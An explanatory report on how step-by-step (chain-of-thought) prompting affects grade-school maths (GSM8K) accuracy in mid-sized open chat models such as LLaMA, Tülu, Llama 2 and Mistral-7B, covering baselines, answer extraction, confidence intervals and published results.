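# How step-by-step prompting changes the grade-school maths accuracy of mid-sized open chat models

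## How the gain from step-by-step prompting is measured

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a language model to write out intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. The prompt can include a short instruction ("Let's think step by step") or a few solved examples placed before the question. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* and reported large improvements on arithmetic word problems. Many researchers have since run the same comparison on newer models, and the improvements they report vary a great deal. Some of that variation comes from differences in the questions used, the rule for marking replies and, most importantly, the baseline that the step-by-step prompt is compared with.

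### Tokens, parameters and chat models

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives every possible next token a probability, a token being a word, part of a word or a few digits. The software picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text until the reply ends. The model's earlier output, such as the line "20 × 50 = 1,000", is therefore part of the input for every later token.

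The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Model names often include the parameter count. For example, Mistral-7B has about 7 billion parameters and Llama-2-70B has about 70 billion. In this report, "mid-sized" means a model in that range, including both ends, and "open" means that anyone can download the parameters and run the model.

A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may follow a question with another question as easily as with an answer. A chat model has been trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and the habits it learns from this training make measurement harder. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) wanted Mistral-7B and the 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 to reply with only a number. The models did not do this reliably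 without examples in the prompt. Four examples were the fewest that worked consistently, and even then the replies needed cleaning up.

### The test: GSM8K

Most of the evidence comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems written by people and introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Most of the problems are for training models, and the other 1,319 form the test set. Each problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and the answer is a number. In a typical one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally; the steps give 8 dozen, then 96 cookies, then 6 each. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI thought a bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem.

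A few of the problems in the set are faulty. Contractors re-solved one another's problems, and the team repaired or discarded those where the answers disagreed. A second check on a smaller subset still found disagreement on 1.7% of the problems. A perfect solver might therefore score a point or two below 100%.

The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen them in training. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (CoT is short for chain of thought), Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) point out that memorisation should narrow the gap between replies with steps and replies without them, because a model could produce a memorised answer without any working.

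### One problem under three conditions

Here is an invented problem in the style of GSM8K:

> A theatre has 20 rows of 50 seats. On Saturday it sells three quarters of its seats at 40 dollars each. How many dollars does it take in?

The solution takes three steps (1,000 seats, 750 sold, 30,000 dollars), and the reference answer is 30000. Researchers give a model such a problem under three main conditions, the last of which has two versions.

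| Condition | What accompanies the problem | A plausible reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced direct answer | "Give only the final number." | "40000" | Wrong |
| Free-form answer | Nothing | "The theatre has 20 × 50 = 1,000 seats. It sold 750 of them, so it took in 750 × 40 = 30,000 dollars." | Right |
| Chain of thought, zero-shot | "Let's think step by step." | "First, the number of seats is 20 × 50 = 1,000. Three quarters of 1,000 is 750. At 40 dollars each, they bring in 30,000 dollars." | Right |
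| Chain of thought, few-shot | Solved examples, such as: "A baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls and sells 50 rolls. How many are left? 6 × 12 = 72. 72 − 50 = 22. The answer is 22." | "20 × 50 = 1,000 seats. Three quarters of 1,000 is 750. 750 × 40 = 30,000. The answer is 30,000." | Right |

The wrong reply in the top row is what a full house would bring in, with the "three quarters" lost along the way.

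The simplest way to force a direct answer is to instruct the model to give only the answer. Another way is to include a few example problems in the prompt, each followed only by its number. Wei and colleagues used these answer-only examples as their baseline. In their opening illustration, they asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6. After an answer-only example, the model replied 27. When the same example included its working, the model calculated 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

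The third method is to set a short output limit, which is risky on its own. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on all 1,319 test questions, changing only the output limit. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. The first score was so low because the solutions were cut off before they reached a number, not because the model tried to give a bare answer and got it wrong. Even a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of the replies, and accuracy was only 51.55%, so a poorly chosen limit can also hide much of the benefit of the written steps.

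A **free-form answer** is what an ordinary user gets by typing in the problem and nothing more. In 2022 this condition hardly needed its own name, but Sprague and colleagues observe that systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 now write steps by default on reasoning problems. This is why the free-form reply in the table looks so much like the ones below it. A comparison between "step by step" and "no special instruction" may therefore be between two answers that both contain steps.

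Zero-shot prompts contain no solved examples, and few-shot prompts contain a handful. The few-shot version of chain-of-thought prompting came first, with eight examples that Wei and colleagues wrote by hand. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) then showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the single sentence "Let's think step by step" could draw out written steps without any examples. Prompts for direct answers can also be zero-shot or few-shot, with examples that give only the answer, and a fair test uses the same number of examples for direct and step-by-step prompts.

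Some prompts do not fit a single category. For example, the chain-of-thought template in Battle and Gollapudi's study gives four examples that show only answers, followed by a cue to reason step by step.

To check that their prompts worked, Sprague and colleagues recorded how far into each reply the answer appeared. In their few-shot chain-of-thought runs on GSM8K, the answer began on average 314 to 651 characters into the reply, depending on the model. They ran the same check on the direct prompts to make sure the answer came early.

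### Marking the replies

The usual score on GSM8K is exact match, which gives a reply one point if its final number equals the reference number and zero otherwise, whatever its steps. A reply can reach the right number by bad reasoning, though this seems to be uncommon. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct replies from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and found two that had reached the right number by coincidence.

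Before a program can compare the numbers, it has to find the model's final answer in its reply, a step called answer extraction. Kojima and colleagues did this with a second prompt. They gave the model its own reasoning followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and took the first number in the output. Most later studies instead apply a fixed rule to the original reply.

The most trivial scoring errors come from how a number is written. A program that compares answers character by character treats "30,000" and "30000" as different, so the two chain-of-thought replies in the table would score zero unless the comma is removed. Battle and Gollapudi added a processing step for this reason. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports a few cases in which a standard scoring program marked "24.0" wrong because the reference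 was 24.

The position of the answer in the reply causes subtler scoring errors. Suppose the theatre reply puts 30000 in a box, as many models do with a final answer, and then adds, "A full house would have brought in 40,000 dollars." A rule that extracts the last number in the reply gets 40000 and marks a correct solution wrong, while a rule that extracts the boxed number marks it right. If the reply instead ends "so the theatre takes in 30,000 dollars", with no box, the last-number rule extracts the correct answer and the box rule extracts nothing.

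Recent studies try several rules in order to extract a model's final answer. *zip2zip++* (2026) looks for the number after the "####" marker, which strict GSM8K scoring expects, and uses the last number if the marker is missing. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looks for the marker, then a boxed answer, then the phrase "the answer is", then the last number.

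Extraction rules can also mark a wrong reply as correct. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024) gives the example of a problem whose answer is 2, where the parser extracts the 2 from the reply "On day 2, Sally bought 9 dolls". Such errors happened only a handful of times across all the models in the study.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on the rule used to extract the final answer from each reply. Verma scored one fixed set of replies at anything from 54.59% to 90.37% by changing only that rule. A parser is unlikely to misread a bare "40000", but it can easily pick the wrong number from a worked solution that contains half a dozen. A poor rule will therefore tend to lower the scores of step-by-step replies more than those of direct ones, making the benefit of steps look smaller than it is.

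### The gain and the share of errors removed

Let $A_{\text{steps}}$ be the accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting and $A_{\text{comp}}$ the accuracy in the comparison condition, both in per cent. The gain, in percentage points, is

$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{steps}} - A_{\text{comp}}$$

and the share of errors removed is the gain divided by the comparison condition's error rate:

$$\text{share of errors removed} = \frac{A_{\text{steps}} - A_{\text{comp}}}{100 - A_{\text{comp}}}$$

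The gain in percentage points and the share of errors removed can rank models differently. With few-shot prompts on GSM8K, Sprague and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 8B at 20.1% when it had to answer directly and 86.4% with written steps, a gain of 66.3 points. The model got 79.9% of the questions wrong when answering directly, so the steps removed 83% of its errors (66.3/79.9). Llama 3.1 70B went from 39.1% to 96.1%. Its gain was smaller, at 57.0 points, but it started with fewer errors, and the steps removed 94% of them (57.0/60.9).

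The share of errors removed can also mislead when accuracy is already high. If the comparison condition scores 97%, one extra point removes a third of the errors, and some of the remaining errors may come from faulty questions that no prompt can fix. Neither number can be interpreted without knowing the comparison condition, because a gain over forced direct answers measures something different from a gain over free-form answers, even for the same model on the same questions.

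### How much of a score is chance

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so it gives nearly the same reply every time, though changes in the underlying software can still alter the text. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens those probabilities, and at temperature zero sampling becomes greedy decoding. Wei, Kojima, Sprague and their colleagues all used greedy decoding. It is convenient, but a greedy score can differ from the average score over many random replies. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) describes a true/false test in which the model's chance of being right varies evenly from one third to certainty across the questions. Random replies would score two thirds on average, while greedy replies would score three quarters, because the model would get every question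 where its chance is above one half and miss the rest.

A single run also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. Miller treats them as a random draw from a larger unseen pool. For an accuracy $p$, as a fraction, on $n$ questions, the standard error is then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. At an accuracy of 50%, where the formula peaks, the standard error is 5.0 points on 100 questions and 1.4 points on the full 1,319. The intervals are thus about 10 points either way in the first case and a little under 3 in the second. At 90% accuracy the standard errors shrink to 3.0 and 0.8 points.

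The smaller sample is not hypothetical. Battle and Gollapudi stopped at 100 questions because the whole test set would have taken weeks of computing.

A gain is the difference between two such scores, so it carries the uncertainty of both. If the runs are treated as independent, its standard error is $\sqrt{SE_{\text{steps}}^2 + SE_{\text{comp}}^2}$. For accuracies of 40% and 10% on 100 questions, the standard error is 5.7 points, and the 30-point gain has a 95% interval of roughly 19 to 41 points. This is enough to show that the steps helped, but not that they helped this model more than another whose gain was 25 points.

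Both conditions nearly always use the same questions. The true uncertainty is then usually smaller than this, because questions that are hard under one prompt tend to be hard under the other. Miller recommends computing the standard error from the question-by-question differences, which accounts for that correlation. A reader who has only the two published totals cannot do so and has to use the wider interval.

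## 2021 to 2022: Step-by-step prompting appears to need very large models

Cobbe and colleagues, who created GSM8K, were also the first to measure how much written steps help on it, and they used a small model. They fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which means they continued its training on new material, here the GSM8K training problems with worked solutions. The version with 6 billion parameters then solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to output only the final answer, it solved 5.2%.

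The model learned to write steps from thousands of solutions, so this 15.4-point gap is not quite a gain from prompting. Some of it may also be due to a calculator. Cobbe and colleagues marked up the arithmetic in the training solutions so that a program could compute the result whenever the model wrote an equation, which could not help a model that wrote only an answer. Still, a 6-billion-parameter model did about four times as well with steps as without them, so it is a little odd that by the end of 2022 many researchers thought steps helped only models of around 100 billion parameters.

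Increasing model size alone was not helping much. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters clearly beat the small version, but Cobbe and colleagues estimated, using what they admitted was a naive extrapolation, that a fine-tuned model would need $10^{16}$ parameters, more than 50,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems.

### Eight worked examples and five families of models

Wei and colleagues replaced the training with a prompt and left the model's parameters alone. Their eight worked examples and their answer-only baseline used the same problems, so the two prompts differed in nothing but the steps. They tried both on Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 and on OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex. These are their GSM8K scores wherever the model's size is known:

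| Model | Parameters (billions) | Direct answer (%) | With steps (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 0.42 | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 2 | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 0.35 | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
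| UL2 | 20 | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

Making PaLM 67 times larger raised its grade-school maths accuracy from 4.1% to 56.9% with step-by-step prompting, but only from 4.9% to 17.9% without it.

People usually quote a rise from 17.9% to 58.1% for PaLM 540B. The higher score beat the previous best of 55%, which Cobbe and colleagues had reached by fine-tuning GPT-3 175B and having a second model pick the most promising of 100 solutions. But the 58.1% includes corrections from a Python program that recomputed the arithmetic in PaLM's equations. Wei and colleagues' full results give 56.9% without the program and 58.6% with it (the half-point difference from 58.1% presumably comes from a later run). The steps alone therefore added 39.0 points, equal to just under half of the errors PaLM made when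 answering directly.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" also tested whether the steps themselves were responsible for the improvement, using LaMDA 137B, which scored 6.5% with direct answers and 14.3% with steps. Three other kinds of prompt did no better than direct answers. The model scored 5.4% when the examples gave only an equation before the answer, and 6.1% when they gave the reasoning after the answer. It scored 6.4% when they gave a row of dots as long as the equation, which lets the model produce more tokens without any reasoning in them.

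After comparing models of different sizes, Wei and colleagues concluded that step-by-step prompting does better than direct answering only at around 100 billion parameters. They found that smaller models wrote "fluent but illogical" steps. For example, when asked about a 4-foot wire cut into 6-inch pieces, PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24 pieces. PaLM 540B first converted the 4 feet to 48 inches and got 8. Wei and colleagues also read 45 wrong replies from PaLM 62B. Of these, 20 misunderstood the problem, 18 left out a step, and 7 had other faults, such as repetition or invented facts. PaLM 540B corrected a substantial part of each group.

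The smallest models often had a more basic problem, which was that they repeated themselves or never reached an answer that the scoring program could find. A model that runs out of space before answering misses the occasional correct guess it would have made by giving a number immediately. This could by itself explain why step-by-step prompting lowered the scores at the top of each family in the table.

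The scores do not fit a threshold of 100 billion parameters well. PaLM 62B gained 20.3 points, more than twice the gain of LaMDA 137B, which is over twice its size. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues write that step-by-step prompting hurts most models below 10 billion parameters, which matches the table better, though the losses are small. On 1,319 questions, PaLM 8B's drop of 0.8 points is about one standard error and could easily be chance. LaMDA 8B's drop from 3.2% to 1.6% is probably real, but both scores are close to zero.

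The model size at which a gain appears also depends on the questions. On MultiArith, an older set of arithmetic word problems, step-by-step prompting raised PaLM 8B from 4.2% to 15.8% and PaLM 62B from 7.3% to 73.7%. The size of the gain also depends on who writes the example solutions and how. When three people each wrote their own solutions to the eight example problems, LaMDA 137B scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K, and with a deliberately terse set it scored 11.1%. The gains across these four sets ranged from 4.6 to 11.1 points.

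Wei and colleagues called the effect "emergent", meaning that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from small models. They also pointed out that a model's size is usually correlated with other factors, such as the amount of computing used to train it. Their experiments could not separate the effect of size from the effects of these other factors.

### One sentence in place of the examples

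Kojima and colleagues replaced worked examples, which take effort to write, with the phrase "Let's think step by step". Their method runs the model twice, first to produce the working and then to extract the final number. The second run is necessary because, without examples, the model has no pattern to follow for presenting its answer. In the comparison condition, the cue for the number came straight after the problem, so the model had to answer directly.

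Their main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and the one that Wei and colleagues used for the 175-billion row of their table. On GSM8K it went from 10.4% to 40.7%, a gain of 30.3 points, or about a third of its errors. Eight answer-only examples brought it to just 15.6%. Two worked examples gave 41.3%, hardly more than the single sentence, and eight gave 48.7%. (Wei and colleagues had got 46.9% from the same model with the same eight examples, so two teams' runs of one test can differ by a couple of points.)

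The wording of the added sentence mattered a good deal. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 versions on MultiArith with text-davinci-002, which scored 17.7% when answering directly. It scored 78.7% with "Let's think step by step", 57.5% with "Let's think", and 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel."

Kojima and colleagues' results by model size seemed to confirm the threshold. On GSM8K, the sentence raised accuracy from 2.1% to 2.4% for PaLM 8B, from 7.0% to 10.5% for PaLM 62B, and from 12.5% to 43.0% for PaLM 540B. They concluded, in line with the earlier work, that step-by-step reasoning is not effective in smaller models. But PaLM 62B gained only 3.5 points from the sentence, compared with 20.3 points from eight worked examples in the earlier study. A researcher who tested only the zero-shot prompt would therefore have put the threshold much higher than one who tested both.

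Kojima and colleagues also tested five open models on MultiArith, ranging from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters to OPT with 13 billion. All five scored between 1.3% and 3.7%, with or without the sentence "Let's think step by step." People using models like these in 2022 had good reason to think that step-by-step prompting would not help.

The same data suggested that size was not the only factor. Kojima and colleagues tested three models from the largest class of GPT-3, which differed in the further training that OpenAI had given them. Adding the sentence raised the original model's accuracy on MultiArith from 3.3% to 19.0%. Accuracy rose from 8.0% to 47.8% for text-davinci-001, an early instruction-following version, and from 17.7% to 78.7% for text-davinci-002. The gain was 15.7 points for the original model and 61.0 points for text-davinci-002, though the two were the same size as far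 as anyone outside OpenAI could tell.

### LLaMA and Tülu in 2023

Early in 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters. If step-by-step prompting helped only models with at least 100 billion parameters, none of the four would have gained from it. *RESPROMPT* (Jiang, Shakeri and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary chain-of-thought prompting with a new style of worked example, in which each step restates the earlier results it depends on. With eight ordinary worked examples, LLaMA scored 10.9%, 20.1%, 37.1% and 52.2% on GSM8K, from the smallest model to the largest. The paper also gives scores of 27.0%, 36.5%, 51.0% and 60.0% for Tülu, a version of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions.

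These scores were high for 2023. LLaMA 65B with steps scored higher than the 46.9% that Wei and colleagues got from GPT-3 175B, and Tülu 65B scored higher than PaLM 540B. But the comparison has no direct-answer column. It shows that accuracy with steps rises with model size, but that could happen even if the steps didn't help, if larger models were better at the problems under every prompt.

Elsewhere, Jiang and colleagues give one direct-answer score for the LLaMA family, 13.7% for LLaMA 65B with eight answer-only examples. Step-by-step prompting therefore raised the model's score by 38.5 points, almost exactly PaLM 540B's gain, though LLaMA 65B is about an eighth of the size.

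Jiang and colleagues copied their Tülu scores from *How Far Can Camels Go?* by Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), who made the Tülu models by fine-tuning LLaMA on a mixture of seven instruction datasets, some written by people and some produced with the help of OpenAI's models. An appendix to that paper gives GSM8K scores both with and without steps, which the copied row does not, for LLaMA and Tülu at every size. Wang and colleagues gave the models eight examples in each condition, used greedy decoding, and took the last number in the reply as the answer.

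| Parameters (billions) | LLaMA, direct (%) | LLaMA, with steps (%) | Gain (points) | Tülu, direct (%) | Tülu, with steps (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.0 | 10.0 | +5.0 | 7.0 | 25.0 | +18.0 |
| 13 | 7.0 | 14.5 | +7.5 | 4.5 | 40.5 | +36.0 |
| 30 | 12.0 | 36.0 | +24.0 | 6.0 | 53.0 | +47.0 |
| 65 | 14.0 | 50.0 | +36.0 | 10.0 | 59.0 | +49.0 |

The Tülu scores here differ slightly from the copied ones. For the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the scores are 27.0% and 36.5% in the study's main text, which match the copied row, but 25.0% and 40.5% in the appendix. Across the four sizes, the differences range from 1 to 4 points. Wang and colleagues tested each model on a random 200 of the 1,319 questions to save time, so 4 points is eight questions.

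With only 200 questions, the smallest gain in the table is doubtful. The 95% interval for LLaMA 7B's 5.0-point gain runs from about zero to 10, treating the two runs as independent. Tülu 7B's 18.0-point gain has an interval of roughly 11 to 25, so it is clearly above zero, and the evidence for the larger gains is stronger still. The LLaMA scores agree reasonably well with those of Jiang and colleagues, who used the whole test set. The 65-billion-parameter model scored 14.0% without steps and 50.0% with them in one study, and 13.7% and 52.2% in the other. The only sizeable disagreement is for the 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 14.5% with steps in one study and 20.1% in the other.

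The size threshold does not hold for LLaMA, although the base model's gain from step-by-step prompting still grows from 5 points to 36 as the model gets larger. Instruction training increases the gain at every size, mainly by making the step-by-step answers more accurate. Tülu's direct answers are slightly more accurate than LLaMA's at 7 billion parameters (7.0% against 5.0%) and slightly less accurate at the three larger sizes.

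The gain from step-by-step prompting depended on the instruction training data. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on each dataset separately. After training on 100,000 examples with reasoning written by people, the model scored 6.5% on direct answers and 27.5% with steps, a larger gain than Tülu 7B's. After training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and mostly short replies generated by an OpenAI model, it scored 7.0% on direct answers and 7.5% with steps. They suspected that a model does well on a task like GSM8K only if its training data represents such tasks well. Their result at 7 billion parameters is close to what Cobbe and colleagues saw at 6 billion in 2021, when they trained a small model on worked solutions.

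The base model also made a difference. OPT and Pythia, two open models nearly the same size as LLaMA 7B, learned from much less text. OPT was trained on 180 billion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion, against a trillion for LLaMA. Neither base model gained from worked examples. OPT fell from 7.0% to 3.0% and Pythia from 4.5% to 3.5%. After Wang and colleagues gave both the same instruction training as Tülu, the gains were 10.5 points for OPT and 12.0 for Pythia, compared with 18.0 for Tülu 7B. At about 7 billion parameters, the gain from steps ranged from nothing to 21 points, depending on what the model had learned from.

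## 2023 to early 2024: Llama 2 chat and Mistral with and without written steps

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and Mistral AI released Mistral-7B two months later. Both came in base and chat versions, so people could run an instruction-trained model without doing the kind of training that had produced Tülu. Several groups tested these models on GSM8K with and without written steps. Written steps raised the chat versions' accuracy by about 25 to 50 points, though the gain for any one model depends a good deal on who ran the test.

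Battle and Gollapudi, of VMware's language research lab, published one of these tests in February 2024, more or less as a by-product of studying whether encouraging a model improves its maths. They tried every form of encouragement both with and without written steps.

### Sixty system messages

The encouragement went into the system message, a passage placed ahead of the user's question that tells a chat model how to behave. Battle and Gollapudi built each message from three parts:

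- an opener, which was one of four compliments (such as "You are as smart as ChatGPT." or "You are an expert mathematician.") or nothing
- a task description, which told the model to solve or to answer the following maths problem, or nothing
- a closer, which was a plea ("I really need your help!"), a promise that the task would be fun, advice to breathe deeply and think carefully, or nothing

This gives 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 messages, including a blank one. With two conditions and 100 questions, each model wrote 12,000 replies.

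Battle and Gollapudi tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 (the first chat version of Mistral-7B), Llama-2-13B-chat and Llama-2-70B-chat. They scored every prompt on the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 questions of the GSM8K test set, because people starting a real project rarely have more data than that.

### What separated the two conditions

Battle and Gollapudi put four examples in every prompt because, without them, the models did not reliably reply with just a number. They used the last four questions of the test set as the examples in both conditions, so the conditions differed only in the cue to reason.

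None of the four examples includes any working. One asks how many slices each person gets when Henry and three friends share seven pizzas, each cut into eight slices, and is followed only by "Answer: 14". In the condition without steps, the prompt ended with the test question and "Answer:", which forced a direct answer because the natural continuation was a number.

In the step-by-step condition, the format description at the top of the prompt had an extra line for reasoning, and the prompt ended with "Reasoning: Let's think step by step in order to". The four examples in the prompt gave only the number, without any reasoning, but the model had to finish that sentence, work through the problem and then give its answer.

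This is an odd mix of few-shot and zero-shot prompting, since the sentence asks for steps but the examples leave them out. The examples may have kept some replies too short and so made the measured gain slightly too small, but Battle and Gollapudi did not run a version with worked examples, so there is no way to tell.

The description of the experiment gives no temperature or other decoding setting, but the scores look like the result of greedy decoding. When Llama-2-13B answered the 100 questions directly, 52 of the system messages scored 7% and eight scored 8%. All eight of those messages ended with "I really need your help!" They were also one question ahead on the first 25 and the first 50 questions, so a single question probably accounts for the difference. Random sampling would probably have scattered the extra correct answer over messages with other endings.

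### Results on 100 questions

| Model | System message | Direct answer (%) | With steps (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 9 | 35 | +26 | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | Average of 60 | 10.5 | 40.3 | +29.8 | 33% |
| Llama-2-13B | None | 7 | 47 | +40 | 43% |
| Llama-2-13B | Average of 60 | 7.1 | 45.4 | +38.3 | 41% |
| Llama-2-70B | None | 18 | 63 | +45 | 55% |
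| Llama-2-70B | Average of 60 | 16.3 | 66.2 | +49.9 | 60% |

All three models solved less than a fifth of the questions without written steps, whichever of the 60 messages they were given, and at least three times as many with steps. Llama-2-13B scored lowest of the three without steps but higher than Mistral-7B with them.

The smaller subsets are much less informative. On the first 10 questions, all three models scored 10% without steps, or one right answer, under all 60 messages. With no system message, the gains on those 10 questions were 10 points for Mistral-7B, 30 for Llama-2-13B and 50 for Llama-2-70B. On 100 questions they were 26, 40 and 45. The largest model's gain was therefore five times the smallest's on the first 10 questions, but less than twice as large on 100.

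### How much the wording mattered

Changing the system message moved the scores much more when the model wrote steps.

| Model | Direct answer: lowest to highest (%) | Standard deviation (points) | With steps: lowest to highest (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 8 to 11 | 0.7 | 35 to 44 | 1.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 7 to 8 | 0.3 | 41 to 49 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 16 to 18 | 0.5 | 62 to 70 | 1.8 |

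(For the 70-billion model's direct answers, the text of the paper gives a standard deviation ten times larger, 0.050 as a fraction. The 60 individual scores agree with the 0.5 points shown here.)

Some of the difference is expected. A score near 10% can't fall much, and the wording has few chances to change a one-number reply, while a worked solution has many points where a slightly different phrase can change what follows.

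The gain from step-by-step prompting is far larger than these differences in wording. Even the lowest-scoring step-by-step prompt beat the highest-scoring direct prompt by 24 points for Mistral-7B (35 minus 11), 33 points for Llama-2-13B and 44 points for Llama-2-70B.

Telling a model to think carefully made almost no difference when it had to answer immediately. The closer "Take a deep breath and think carefully." never raised a direct score by more than two points over the blank message, and it lowered Llama-2-70B's score by one or two.

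Battle and Gollapudi found no system message that worked for every model. When Mistral-7B wrote steps, it scored lowest with the blank message, so any encouragement helped it. Llama-2-13B scored 47% with the blank message, and only three of the other 59 messages did better. When Llama-2-70B answered directly, it was most accurate with no system message, but when it wrote steps, it was slightly more accurate on average with one.

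Battle and Gollapudi also used software that had each model write new prompts for itself and kept whichever scored best on a separate set of questions. The most successful prompt, which Llama-2-70B wrote, treated the maths problem as a mission on a starship and opened the answer with "Captain's Log, Stardate". They took this as a sign that a fondness for Star Trek can improve the model's mathematical reasoning. The prompt scored 66% on the 50 questions used to choose it, but 52% on the first 50 test questions, where a blank system message scored 60%.

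The standard deviations in the table measure how much a score varies when the system message changes and the 100 questions stay the same. They leave out variation from randomly sampling repeated answers to the same prompt, because no prompt appears to have been run more than once. They also leave out variation from the choice of questions. Treating them as error bars, for example by writing Mistral-7B's average as 40.3% plus or minus 1.8, would imply more precision than a test of 100 questions can give.

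### How certain the gains are

The uncertainty from the choice of questions can be worked out from the scores. For Llama-2-13B with no system message, the accuracies are 0.47 with steps and 0.07 without, so the standard error of the gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.47 \times 0.53}{100} + \frac{0.07 \times 0.93}{100}} = 0.056$$

or 5.6 points. The 95% interval is therefore 40 points plus or minus 11. The same sum gives 26 plus or minus 11 for Mistral-7B and 45 plus or minus 12 for Llama-2-70B. All three intervals are a long way from zero.

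This formula treats the two conditions as independent, although they share the same 100 questions. For Llama-2-13B, the published totals show that this matters little. The model solved seven questions without written steps. The interval for its gain is between plus or minus 9.6 points, if it also solved all seven with steps, and plus or minus 12.1 points, if it solved none of them with steps.

It is much less certain that the gain grows with model size. Llama-2-70B gained 5 points more than Llama-2-13B, but that difference combines the errors of four scores, so its 95% interval runs from 11 points in the smaller model's favour to 21 in the larger one's. The interval is probably narrower than this because all four scores come from the same questions, but it would have to be less than a third as wide to exclude zero. Using the averages over 60 messages raises the difference to 11.6 points.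 The interval stays about as wide, because averaging reduces only the variation from wording and the scores still come from the same 100 questions.

The average gains were 30 points for Mistral-7B, 38 for Llama-2-13B and 50 for Llama-2-70B. They rise with model size, but only the two Llama models belong to the same family. The gap between the gains for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B is 19 points, plus or minus 16, which narrowly excludes zero. These two models differ in much more than size, since different companies trained them on different text and gave them different instruction training. The publishers' own GSM8K scores, which Battle and Gollapudi quote for comparison, are 52% for Mistral-7B, 29% for Llama-2-13B and 57% for Llama-2-70B, so by those figures the smallest model is nearly level with the largest. However, neither company had published its prompts, and the figures may belong to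 the base models.

### A second hundred questions

All of these intervals are reliable only if the first 100 questions are typical of the test set, and Battle and Gollapudi's results give some reason to doubt that they are. When they ran each model's best encouraging message, with steps, on 100 other questions from near the end of the test set, accuracy fell from 43% to 23% for Mistral-7B, from 47% to 25% for Llama-2-13B, and from 70% to 39% for Llama-2-70B.

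They treat a drop like this as a sign that the message generalises badly, but that can explain only a small part of it. The chosen messages had beaten the average message by only 2 to 4 points on the first 100 questions, so choosing them for their scores there could have inflated their results only slightly. Scores on two random sets of 100 questions should also usually differ by less than about 13 points, and these differ by 20 to 31. The later questions may be harder, or something else about the set-up may have changed. The software's optimised prompts scored 40% to 61% on the second set, but the software had chosen them for doing well on those same questions.

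Battle and Gollapudi report no direct-answer scores for the second set, so the gain there is unknown, but it cannot be larger than the score with steps. That limits it to 23 points for Mistral-7B, 25 for Llama-2-13B and 39 for Llama-2-70B, all well below the average gains on the first 100 questions. The 40-point gain for Llama-2-13B is probably too high for the whole test set.

### Larger tests of Llama 2

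Two studies from late 2023 used at least ten times as many questions. Crispino, Montgomery and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Instructs Large Language Models to be General Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested all three sizes of Llama 2 chat on 1,000 GSM8K questions. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested two of the base models on all 1,319. Both studies used zero-shot prompts and greedy decoding. The table's chat rows come from the first study and its base rows from the second, with intervals calculated as before.

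| Llama 2 model | Questions | Without steps (%) | With steps (%) | Gain (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat | 1,000 | 3.1 | 30.0 | +26.9 | ±3.0 |
| 13B chat | 1,000 | 5.2 | 32.6 | +27.4 | ±3.2 |
| 70B chat | 1,000 | 2.2 | 54.6 | +52.4 | ±3.2 |
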